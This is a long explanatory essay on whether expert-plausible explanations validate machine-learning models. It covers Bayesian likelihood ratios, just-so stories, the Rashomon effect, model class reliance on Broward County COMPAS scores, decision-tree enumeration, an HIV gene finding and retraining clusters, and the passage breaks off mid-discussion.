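# What a plausible explanation validates when equally accurate models disagree

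## What it means for an explanation to match expert knowledge

Large machine-learning models make predictions from patterns in data that are usually too numerous and complex for a person to read. Interpretability research, also called explainable AI, develops methods for describing how these models arrive at their outputs. Those descriptions need checking, and the easiest way is to show them to someone who knows the subject. If a heart disease model turns out to rely on risk factors that cardiologists recognize, its developers often report that the explanation matches domain knowledge and treat the model as more credible.

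*Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (Li, 2026) is a typical example of an explanation that matches expert knowledge. Li trained ten kinds of model on the records of 2,169 patients, each labelled high or low risk, and then analysed the best performer. The most influential input was left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Diabetes, age, high blood pressure and serum creatinine (a marker of kidney function) came next. That list would not surprise a cardiologist. Li calls the result a "quantitative validation" of the dominance of ejection fraction, but also asks for a further test against independent clinical outcomes.

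A model here is a function that takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an output, such as a probability of heart failure. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a collection of past cases. Held-out accuracy is how often the model is right on cases from the same collection that the analyst kept out of training; Li kept out 434. A feature attribution is a score for how much an input contributed to the model's output. Li used two popular attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to calculate each input's average marginal contribution to the output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one case and takes the scores from the linear model.

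An explanation's plausibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, including how well it fits what experts believe, while faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes. A cardiologist can judge the plausibility of Li's ranking by looking at it, but not its faithfulness.

### Three claims behind one ranking

An expert's approval of Li's ranking could support three different claims. The first is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that this model really does compute its risk score mainly from ejection fraction. The second is that the model will go on giving sound scores for new cases, at another hospital or next year. The third is that a weak ejection fraction, diabetes and the other factors in the ranking are what put people at risk of heart failure. Authors easily move from one claim to another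 because the same bar chart illustrates all three. Yet a model may fail everywhere except in the data it came from, even if the explanation of it is perfectly faithful, and an unfaithful explanation may happen to list the true causes of a disease.

*Machine learning approaches for tuberculosis prevalence and risk factor association*, a study of patient records from health facilities in Kigali, Rwanda, treats an explanation's plausibility as evidence of its faithfulness. The top-ranked input was whether the disease was in the lungs. Age and body mass index also ranked near the top, and diabetes and HIV status contributed. Most of these are established risk factors, and the researchers take the ranking to suggest that the model relied on clinically interpretable characteristics "rather than artifacts of the diagnostic process". That claim about how the model works rests on how familiar the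 list looks. But the researchers also explain that disease in the lungs matters because pulmonary cases are more likely to get bacteriological confirmation, which is surely part of the diagnostic process. They had removed diagnostic and operational variables before this analysis, which is better evidence for their conclusion than the ranking is.

The claim about the world can fail even more completely. *Identifying predictors of student depression through validated machine learning pipelines* (Washton, Owens and colleagues, 2026) compared six standard algorithms and two versions of a seventh on 27,901 student records, and kept the version whose held-out accuracy rose steadily with more training data. History of suicidal thoughts was the strongest predictor, which would surprise no clinician. Its normalised importance was 1.0, ahead of academic pressure (0.57) and financial stress (0.31).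 The paper describes such a ranking as "an empirical window into the etiology of depression among students" and suggests that screening for suicidal thoughts, workload management and financial support may do most to reduce depression.

But the records are synthetic, and no student answered a questionnaire. An algorithm produced each depression label from a weighted combination of the other columns, to imitate realistic relationships. The ranking therefore recovers, at best, what the dataset's maker already believed about depression. Washton and colleagues disclose that the data are synthetic and ask for validation on real clinical data before anyone acts on the findings. Their checks on the training process can show that a model learned this dataset properly, but not what makes students depressed.

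The same doubt applies, less strongly, to Li's data. The records come from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, and the documentation does not describe how the high-risk and low-risk labels were assigned. If the dataset's creator defined "high risk" partly by a cut-off on ejection fraction, then ejection fraction would top the ranking regardless of its actual relation to heart risk.

### Many models for one dataset

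Often a dataset does not single out one model, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about the world from a model. The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes his definition, that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" in a class of functions, all with about the same minimum error rate. Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Each runs the standard checks and is convinced that their model is right, yet the two models "give different pictures of nature's mechanism".

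Later work turned the effect into a definite object. Take a class of models F, a measure of average error L, a reference model f* (usually the best in the class) and a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is every model in the class whose error is within that tolerance of the reference:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

If the best model errs on 12% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that errs on 13% or fewer. These models can differ a good deal in model reliance, the factor by which a model's error grows when one input is scrambled. The set depends on the class and the tolerance, and the analyst chooses both.

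Rudin attributes the effect to noise. When the outcome is partly random given the inputs, as it is in most medical records, many models perform about equally well. The effect may be weaker when the input settles the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or does not. Rudin concludes that if many models are equally good, some of them are probably simple enough for a person to read. Li's results fit that pattern, since logistic regression beat the more complex methods, though by a small margin. On ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing), logistic regression scored 0.945, and three of the more complex models scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Li explained only the logistic regression model, so we don't know whether the runners-up would have produced the same list.

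Underspecification is a related problem, in which a training procedure can return many models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose two heart-failure models tie on held-out patients. Both rely mostly on ejection fraction, but for borderline patients one relies on a quirk in how a particular hospital records sodium levels. Their feature rankings would look much alike, and a cardiologist would approve of both. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish them either, because the held-out patients come from the same hospital and their records share the quirk. The models would behave differently when a second hospital installed the software.

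### When a match counts as evidence

As the sodium example illustrates, a match with expert knowledge supports a claim only if the match is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The cardiologist was about equally likely to approve the sound model and the flawed one, so the approval doesn't help determine which one the hospital bought.

Bayes' theorem gives the rule a number:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the claim is true) / P(match if the claim is false)

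The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the match provides no evidence, and the further it rises above 1, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose, using invented but not unreasonable figures, that a finding has a 0.3 chance of being true before anyone looks at its explanation. Experts find the explanation plausible for 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Out of 1,000 such findings, 300 are true, of which 270 look plausible, and 700 are false, of which 140 look plausible. So 270 of the 410 plausible findings are true. An expert's opinion is therefore valuable on these figures, because a plausible explanation raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.66 and an implausible one lowers it to about 0.05.

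The conclusion depends mostly on the 20% figure, which authors rarely try to estimate and which can be far higher than it looks. Li describes all fifteen inputs in the heart-failure data as established cardiovascular risk factors, each with a documented mechanism linking it to the disease. Whichever input came first would therefore have had a respectable medical explanation. It is more informative that ejection fraction came first than that a known risk factor did.

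Li also reports that SHAP and LIME agreed completely on the top three inputs. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each input one fixed coefficient, and both methods largely recover those coefficients. Their agreement is some evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, but no evidence that the model learned anything true about heart failure, since one would expect the methods to agree either way.

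Choosing among explanations weakens the evidence further. Suppose the analyst has ten independent explanations and reports the most plausible. Each explanation of a false finding still has only a 20% chance of looking plausible, but the chance that all ten look implausible is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. A false finding therefore yields at least one plausible explanation 89% of the time. Even if a true finding always yields one, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.89, or 1.12, and the probability that the finding is true rises from 0.3 to at most about 0.32. The first few explanations cause most of this loss, since the maximum probability is already down to 0.47 with three to choose from and 0.39 with five.

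Real explanations of one dataset are seldom independent, so ten of them may count as only three or four in this calculation. But an analyst can easily produce ten by changing the model, the random seed, the attribution method, that method's settings, or which inputs the discussion section emphasizes. Selection can then occur without any cheating, because researchers look for a bug when a ranking seems strange and write it up when it seems sensible. Li chose the model by its performance before explaining it, so the ten algorithms in that study do not count as ten draws. The remedy is to settle the model and the method first, or at least to report how many explanations the analyst looked at.

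### Just-so stories

Biologists had this argument decades earlier about just-so stories, which are accounts of why a trait exists that sound right but that nobody has tested. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made it a term of criticism in the late 1970s. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) objected to the habit of splitting an organism into traits, inventing a use for each, and stopping once the invention was consistent with natural selection. "But plausible stories can always be told," they wrote. The hard part is finding a criterion for identifying the right one.

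Gould and Lewontin's best example is a study of mountain bluebirds by the biologist David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male attacked the stuffed bird and was also aggressive towards his mate. By the third, he had largely lost interest in the stuffed bird and left his mate alone. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, and called the results consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male might simply have recognised the dummy by the second visit. Barash could have tested between the two explanations by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he had not done so.

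When Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment on eastern bluebirds, the males were never aggressive toward their mates. The team proposed that replacement females might be scarce in that species, making jealousy too risky for males, and concluded that both sets of results were consistent with evolutionary theory. A different species may well behave differently, so the repeat does not prove Barash wrong about mountain bluebirds. But if both aggression and its absence count as a match with the theory, the likelihood ratio is 1 before any data are collected.

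Barash has since replied that "just-so story" is merely a rude name for a hypothesis. He has a point, because every good explanation was once untested. The label is a fair criticism only of people who propose an explanation and don't go on to test it.

Naomi Saphra extended the criticism to neural networks in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. She criticizes research that examines only a finished model and ignores how training produced it. Researchers find a neuron that responds to one kind of word, or an attention pattern that resembles grammar (attention is how a language model weighs some words in a text against others), and conclude that the model uses it. Drawing on biology, Saphra suggests that the neuron or pattern could instead be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that does nothing.

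One of Saphra's examples is the claim that a language model groups words by their place in a sentence's grammatical tree. The evidence is that grammatical neighbours have similar internal representations. But grammatical neighbours such as "football" and "match" also occur together a lot, and co-occurrence alone would produce the same similarity. Saphra thinks the grammatical explanation has better support here for some models, because they learn short-range patterns first and learn longer ones more easily when they can build on familiar short phrases.

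Saphra had to apply the lesson to her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which handled unfamiliar data differently. They suspected that training runs were getting stuck in separate regions, but one cluster might have held slower runs that would eventually catch up. To check, the team looked at models saved partway through training. Those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, as expected if runs were getting stuck, though some other models did cross over to the better cluster. Saphra does not claim that every finding needs this treatment. A finished model is enough to establish that a neuron activates when some property is present, and claims about causes need interventions because observing training cannot establish them.

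### Claims that could fail

The bluebird accounts were not falsifiable, meaning that no possible test could show them to be wrong. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that interpretability research relies too heavily on intuition, mostly from striking individual examples, and that this has in some cases led to "illusory progress". Pictures of the image regions important to a network are a good source of ideas. They become evidence about the network when someone derives from them a claim that a further experiment could contradict.

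Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make that demand and add two more. An interpretation should be reproducible, meaning that it holds across repeated runs and on inputs unlike the training data, and predictive, meaning that it specifies what the model will do in untested conditions. They illustrate this with an imaginary model that translates English into Spanish. Spanish marks grammatical gender, so "the doctor" must become either *el doctor* or *la doctora*. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that causes the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and is biased, or it might detect men, in which case the neuron is working correctly.

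The neuron could plausibly detect doctors or men, and both readings fit every sentence in the training data perfectly. More sentences of the same kind can't distinguish them, but a sentence about a female doctor can, because the neuron should respond if it detects doctors and stay quiet if it detects men. The wording of an explanation also affects what a test can show. Almost any result would be consistent with "This neuron has something to do with medicine," while a response to a single male plumber would disprove "This neuron responds to doctors and to nothing else."

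Lee and colleagues graded four common families of interpretability methods against their three standards and found that none currently meets all three. These are their own judgements in a position paper, so the exact grades matter less than the fact that researchers sympathetic to the field gave such low ones.

A plausible story can be tested once someone finds the fact it depends on. Gould and Lewontin retell an anecdote in which the philosopher Herbert Spencer reasoned on the spot that fingerprint ridges exist to protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he placed in the valleys between the ridges. Francis Galton replied that the argument was beautiful and deserved to be true, but that the openings are along the tops of the ridges.

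### What expert knowledge can contribute

Expert knowledge is still useful for setting the prior. The calculation above began with a prior probability of 0.3, and choosing a sensible prior takes background knowledge. An analyst who gave the same prior to ejection fraction and to the patient's record number would be ignoring what cardiologists already know.

Experts are also good at noticing when something has gone wrong. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers could read the logistic models. Their comments helped the team find faults in the data and restate the problem, which improved overall accuracy. That improvement, rather than the engineers' approval of the models, showed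 the value of their knowledge.

When a model's explanation matches something already well established, the match adds little evidence for that fact. If cardiologists are 99% sure that ejection fraction predicts heart failure, a model's agreement, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, raises their confidence only to 99.8%. The match is more useful as a check on the data and method, much as a laboratory tests a scale with a known mass before weighing an unknown one. A model that ranked ejection fraction last would suggest an error such as a scrambled data column. Passing the check also slightly raises confidence in the method's less familiar findings, but a method can recover a strong, obvious effect and still get a faint one wrong.

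Some matches are strong evidence that a finding is sound. Suppose that, before training, cardiologists write down which three of fifteen inputs should matter most, and the model's top three are the same. There are 455 ways to choose three inputs from fifteen, so a ranking with no connection to the disease would match about once in 455 attempts. If a sound finding would produce the exact trio even half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 228, which raises the probability that the finding is sound from 0.3 to 0.99. The evidence is this strong because the prediction was specific and made in advance, and the analyst had only one attempt.

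The calculation only compares the finding with chance, but chance is often not the most plausible alternative explanation. In the student depression data, the labels came from a formula that already included the risk factors. Even if psychiatrists had named the top three predictors in advance, with odds of hundreds to one against doing so by chance, the match would have been no evidence about students.

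## Recidivism scores in Broward County: how widely good models can differ

Courts in the United States use computer-generated risk scores to help decide on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, now part of Equivant, keeps the formula secret. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but critics worry that it relies on race indirectly through correlated inputs.

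Outsiders can't inspect the COMPAS formula, but they can see the scores it gave to thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They can train a model to imitate those scores and see which inputs it relies on, but because of the Rashomon effect, a second imitation could be just as accurate and rely on different inputs. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore asked in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex.

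They began with the model reliance of a single model, where scrambling an input means giving each person a value that belongs to someone else:

MR(f) = error of f with the input scrambled / error of f with the data intact

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the error. The same calculation works for several inputs scrambled together. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set R(ε):

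MCR−(ε) = the smallest MR(f) among all f in R(ε)

MCR+(ε) = the largest MR(f) among all f in R(ε)

If the minimum is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the input. A maximum close to 1 means that none of them relies on it much, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy.

### Two copies of one input

A small invented case shows how wide the range can be. Suppose a dataset records the same quantity x twice, as x1 and x2, and that x has variance 1. The outcome is y = x + noise, where the noise has variance 0.5. Consider the models

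f = b·x1 + (1 − b)·x2

Since the two copies are identical, f equals x for any value of b. All these models therefore make the same predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.5, so no amount of data of this kind could distinguish one value of b from another.

Now scramble x1, writing x′ for the value taken from another person. The model's output becomes b·x′ + (1 − b)·x, which misses y by b·(x − x′) + noise. The difference between two independent values of x has variance 2, so the error rises to 2b² + 0.5. Dividing by the original 0.5 gives

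MR on x1 = 1 + 4b²

Fisher and colleagues' general formula for linear models gives the same answer. By symmetry, reliance on x2 is 1 + 4(1 − b)².

| b | Error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 | Reliance on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 17 | 5 | 5 |

An expert who believes that x1 drives the outcome would approve of the model with b = 1 and reject the one with b = 0, although both make the same prediction in every case. The data determine the reliance on the pair of variables, which is 5 for every b, but not how to divide it between them.

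The last row shows why the choice of model class matters. The value of b can exceed 1. For example, the model 2·x1 − x2 also equals x, and its reliance on x1 is 17. A linear class with no limit on its coefficients has no maximum reliance here, so any finite maximum comes from a limit that the analyst imposed.

A reliance of 1 can also mislead. The model with b = 0 does not use x1, but its output always equals x1. If x1 recorded a defendant's race and x2 were a perfect proxy for it, the developer could truthfully report that the model does not rely on race, even though its scores would correspond exactly to race.

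### What accurate imitations of COMPAS rely on

Fisher and colleagues used the records of 3,373 Broward County defendants listed in the data as African-American or Caucasian, and excluded other groups because they had too few records. Their models predicted each defendant's COMPAS violent recidivism score, rather than whether the defendant went on to reoffend. They labelled three inputs "admissible" (age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony) and two "inadmissible" (race and sex), but did not intend either label as a legal category.

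The team chose a flexible class of models that predict a defendant's score as the average score plus a weighted sum of that defendant's similarities to 500 others. These models can capture curves and interactions, and a cap on the overall size of the weights keeps them from fitting noise. The team used those 500 defendants to train a reference model and set the tolerance at 10% of its estimated error, then used the remaining 2,873 to measure reliance.

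The class contains infinitely many models, so Fisher and colleagues could not find the extremes by trying each one. They searched for the model that minimises a weighted combination of ordinary error and scrambled error, and adjusted the weight until the result gave a tight limit on reliance. The method works when training the model is a well-behaved optimisation problem. They left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

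| Inputs scrambled | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the reference model's squared error by 9%, but it could raise the error of other models within the tolerance by up to 56%. Anyone who looked only at the reference model would conclude that race and sex hardly matter. Two analysts could publish accurate imitations, one that ignores race and sex entirely and one that relies on them noticeably, and each would describe their own model correctly.

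Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score, possibly none, and a smaller role than the admissible inputs. The estimated ranges support that ordering, since the top of the range for race and sex (1.56) is below the bottom of the range for the admissible inputs (1.77). The confidence intervals, which account for sampling error, overlap slightly, so the ordering is a little less certain than the estimates alone suggest.

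The more familiar approach is to remove an input, retrain and compare errors. Without race and sex, the retrained model's error was 0.94 times the original, a slight improvement. This shows that an imitation doesn't need race and sex, but it doesn't limit how much another accurate model could use them. Similarly, dropping x1 in the invented case would not increase the error, because x2 can replace it.

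Applying any of these numbers to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the model class contains at least one accurate imitation of COMPAS that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unmeasured proxies. The class need not contain the COMPAS formula, but nobody can check the assumption without access to that formula.

Fisher and colleagues tested what happens when such an assumption fails. They simulated outcomes from a curved formula, analysed them with straight-line models, and checked how often the resulting interval contained the true formula's reliance. The intervals met the 95% target up to a moderate amount of curvature, but not beyond it. An ordinary analysis, which refits one linear model to resampled data, began to fail at lower curvature, though its intervals were two to four times narrower. Larger samples generally made the errors worse, because they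 narrowed the intervals around a biased answer. Nearly all the failures occurred because no accurate straight-line model had the true formula's reliance, rather than because of sampling error.

The class of models in the Broward County study is much more flexible than a straight line, which makes a failure of this kind less likely. But the upper limit of 3.61 for the admissible inputs is the highest reliance that the cap on the weights allows for any model in the class, accurate or not. COMPAS could rely on age and criminal record more than that, and the analysis would not detect it.

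Proxies are a bigger problem for judging whether the score is fair. Arrest rates differ between groups in ways that do not simply reflect who commits crimes, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences, so a count of priors partly stands in for race. Scrambling race leaves that count unchanged. The interval limits how much accurate imitations rely on race and sex as recorded, but it does not measure the racial disparity that enters through a criminal record. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, found that this disparity can vary a lot among models of similar accuracy. They collected sets of if-then rules for predicting recidivism from the COMPAS dataset, and show two with similar accuracy but very different gaps between racial groups in how often they predict reoffending. However, their full collection runs from 56% to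 65% accuracy, which is a wide range for models to count as equally good.

### How many good models there are

Model class reliance gives the two ends of a range but not the number of models in between. For some model classes, researchers can count them. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction, and with ten yes-or-no inputs and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduces TreeFARMS, a program that finds every good tree.

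TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf (an endpoint of the flowchart). It builds trees piece by piece and discards a partial tree, along with every tree that could grow from it, if the score would be too high even with the unfinished branches as accurate as the data allow. It also groups subtrees with equal scores, which saves most of the memory.

On the COMPAS dataset, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, about 10^12 trees scored within 15% of the best. On Monk2, a standard benchmark, the program found about 10^8 trees within 10% of the best in roughly 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random from a statistical model found 488 distinct trees, and other common methods found about 20,000, most of which weren't within that range. An analyst who refits a tree a few dozen times and keeps seeing the same explanation has therefore examined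 only a tiny, unrepresentative part of the set of good trees.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, since a tree that splits on age and then priors can make the same predictions as one that splits on priors and then age. Calculating how much every tree relies on each input is more informative. In the COMPAS dataset, inputs based on prior offences were very important to some good trees. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, the number of visits to bars was the most important input for all good trees. This finding matches common sense, and it doesn't depend on which good tree the analyst picked.

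*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes the enumeration up to a hundred times faster and produces the trees in order, best first. An analyst can then stop after the best hundred instead of guessing in advance a tolerance that might admit a handful of trees or billions. To test whether a hundred is enough, the paper compares the five most important inputs according to the best 100 trees with the five according to the best 10,000. The two lists agreed closely on 26 of 29 datasets. The list from the single best tree agreed closely with the list from the best 10,000 on 19.

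The COMPAS ranges might suggest less stability than this, but Arslan and colleagues measured importance differently. They removed each input and recorded how much worse the best available trees became. As with the two copies, an input with a good substitute looks unimportant on this measure, even if some of the trees rely on it heavily. Two lists can therefore agree on which inputs are hard to replace while individual trees use the replaceable ones very differently.

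We can't count the good models when coefficients are continuous, because there are infinitely many possible settings. For such a class, Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr proposed the Rashomon ratio, which is the volume of the good settings divided by the volume of all permitted settings. For countable classes, Ciaperoni and colleagues use the equivalent ratio, dividing the number of good models by the number of all models. A high ratio suggests that the problem is easy and that a simple, accurate model probably exists.

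In the invented case, the model is b1·x1 + b2·x2, with both coefficients between 0 and 1. Its error is 0.5 + (1 − b1 − b2)², so a tolerance of 10%, or 0.05, allows every pair of coefficients whose sum is within about 0.22 of 1. Those pairs fill 40% of the permitted square, so the ratio is 40%. If the analyst lets the coefficients run from 0 to 2 instead, the area covered by acceptable pairs grows only slightly, but the ratio falls to 11% because the square is four times as large. Ratios from different model classes are therefore hard to compare.

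Noise also affects how many settings count as good. If the noise variance in this example rises from 0.5 to 2, a 10% tolerance rises from 0.05 to 0.2, and the good settings fill 69% of the original square instead of 40%. With the tolerance fixed at 0.05, the share would stay at 40%. So part of the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes from defining "good" as a percentage of the best error, as the tree studies do.

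Rudin attributes another part of the link to how analysts respond to noise. Noisy outcomes make a model's measured error more variable, so complex models do worse on new data. Analysts then switch to a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of that class performs about equally well. Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on test data, and that a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections did slightly worse than his scorecard.

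### Resampling the data, and a gene linked to HIV

All these measures treat the dataset as fixed, but a slightly different sample of cases can produce a very different Rashomon set. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with 124 simulated cases. They drew 500 bootstrap resamples, each made by picking 124 times at random from the original cases, with repeats allowed. The number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand across resamples. They measured reliance as a difference in error, so 0 means no reliance. For one input, the range over good models was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would call the input dispensable given the first resample but essential given the second.

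Their remedy, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, averages over resamples. For input j and any level of reliance k,

RID_j(k) = average, over resamples, of the share of good models whose reliance on j is at most k

Calculating the share within each resample before averaging keeps the resamples with the most good models from dominating the result. Suppose one resample has 10 good models, 9 of which rely on an input, and another has 10,000, of which 2,000 do. The shares are 90% and 20%, which average 55%. Pooling all the models would have given 20%.

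Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems in which they knew which inputs mattered. The new method and four others separated the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones every time, but only the new method gave intervals that contained the true reliance about 95% of the time.

Donnelly and colleagues then applied their method to HIV, which can lie dormant in a patient's cells. Researchers hope to reactivate the dormant virus by finding genes that control its activity. The dataset described gene activity and DNA packaging in 74,031 infected cells from two donors. Donnelly and colleagues took all 7,307 cells with high levels of HIV RNA and an equal number with low levels, kept the 100 measurements that were most predictive individually, and enumerated good decision trees in 738 resamples. The top result was LINC00486, a gene that had no published connection to HIV.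 On average, 78.4% of the good trees relied on it.

The paper cites two kinds of expert knowledge in support. LINC00486 can boost infection by another virus, Epstein–Barr, by activating NF-κB, a protein complex that also regulates HIV. Biologists had also already linked three of the ten highest-ranked genes to HIV, which the paper presents as validation.

The NF-κB explanation came after the result, and the paper offers it only as a possible mechanism. The three known genes are better evidence, but how much better depends on how many of the 100 candidates have some published link to HIV, which the paper does not report. If 30 do, a random ten would include three on average. Nobody could have selected LINC00486 for its familiarity, which counts in the finding's favour, and the simulations give an independent reason to trust the method.

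The 78.4% is an average share of good trees, not the probability that the gene affects HIV. Donnelly and colleagues also calculated the older measure, model class reliance, and its range for LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of resamples. They present this as a weakness of the measure, which cannot distinguish a commonly used gene from a useless one. It also means that in almost every resample at least one good tree predicted well without the gene, so LINC00486 is often useful for prediction but rarely indispensable. Resampling cells from only two donors cannot show whether the pattern holds in other people.

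Resampling can't solve the problem of the two copies either. To connect their measure to the true process behind the data, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with nearly the same error as the true process also have nearly the same reliance on each variable. Suppose that x1 really produces y and x2 is only a copy. All the models from b = 0 to b = 1 then have exactly the same error as the true process, but their reliance on x1 runs from 1 to 5. Every resample contains the same pair of copies, so the average never converges on the right answer. Genes that switch on and off together cause a milder version of this problem. For LINC00486, the paper proposes an experiment on what the gene does, which is the right next step.

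### Choosing a model because it fits

Rudin and her collaborators see a large Rashomon set as an opportunity rather than a nuisance. If a thousand models are about equally accurate, users can choose one that is simple, fair or easy to calculate by hand and lose almost no accuracy. Xin and colleagues add that users might want a model that agrees with a causal hypothesis or "simply domain intuition". In their view, a learning algorithm should return all the good models so that people can choose among them.

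Rudin expects the risk of reoffending to fall with age and then level off, so she considers a model that is linear in age inappropriate. If some accurate models have the expected shape and others have an odd bump at age 43, it is sensible to choose one with the expected shape. Knowledge about age and crime comes from many other studies, and a model consistent with it will probably do better on new defendants than one that fits a quirk of the Broward County records.

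But once an expert has chosen a model because it fits their knowledge, the fit is no longer evidence for that knowledge or for the model. Suppose a criminologist's requirements are so strict that only one good tree in a million meets them. A Rashomon set of 10^12 trees would still contain a million that qualify, and a search would find one whether or not the criminologist is right about crime. The probability of a match is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. In the invented case, someone who believes x1 matters can choose b = 1, a rival who believes x2 matters can choose b = 0, and each will have a model with an error of 0.5 that fits their theory.

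When a finished paper reports that a model "agrees with clinical knowledge", readers usually can't tell whether the researchers discovered the agreement or required it when they selected the model.

The Rashomon set can still provide evidence if the analyst examines it before choosing a model. If 95% of the good trees show risk falling with age without being required to, the data favour that pattern within this class of models. If none of them do, the criminologist should question the belief that risk falls with age, or the records.

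Results can also support the criminologist's belief about age if the choice of tree did not guarantee them. The criminologist could choose a tree for its treatment of age and, without changing it, test it on defendants from another county against trees that were equally accurate in Broward County but treat age differently. If the chosen tree predicts reoffending better, that supports the belief, because a tree chosen to fit a mistaken belief would not have this advantage.

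## Retrained models: the same predictions for different reasons

Most analysts train a model, change a setting, train it again, and explain the version they keep, rather than enumerating a Rashomon set. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) examines how much the explanation depends on that choice. Its procedure trains one kind of model many times on the same data, explains each run, and checks whether the explanations form one cluster or several.

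The main experiments used logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use. The first dataset contains thirty measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 breast tumours, labelled malignant or benign. The second is the COMPAS dataset from Broward County, which Bensmail used to predict whether about 7,200 defendants would reoffend within two years. Bensmail split each dataset into training and test cases in ten ways and trained 1,000 models on each split. The models differed in a setting called C, which ranged from 0.01 to 100 and controls how strongly training penalises large coefficients (a small C means a strong penalty). Each model's explanation listed the average size of each input's SHAP scores.

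| Dataset | Average accuracy, by split | Clusters in every split | Runs in the larger cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 95.6% to 97.6% | 2 | 64% to 67% |
| COMPAS | 68.2% to 69.8% | 2 | 68% to 74% |

Within each split, the models in the two clusters were almost equally accurate. On the tumour data, explanations in one cluster emphasised the size of the nuclei, while those in the other gave more weight to their shape and variability. When Bensmail fixed C at 1, the explanations formed a single cluster in every split.

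A pathologist would probably find both tumour explanations plausible. Bensmail treats the fact that they make clinical sense as a sign that the clusters are more than noise, but almost any shortlist of the thirty measurements would make clinical sense, as would almost any shortlist of the risk factors in Li's heart-failure data.

### Two clusters or one continuum

The explanations may not really fall into two groups. Before clustering, EvoXplain subtracts the average explanation from each run's explanation and rescales the result to length 1. Suppose each explanation were a single number, and varying C spread the runs evenly from 0 to 10. Subtracting the average, 5, and rescaling would turn every value below 5 into −1 and every value above 5 into 1. The even spread would become two clusters, with the average in the gap between them. Real explanations contain many numbers and trace a curve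 as C changes, so the effect would be weaker, but it could account for much of the separation that Bensmail reports. Fixing C doesn't rule this out, because it removes the spread.

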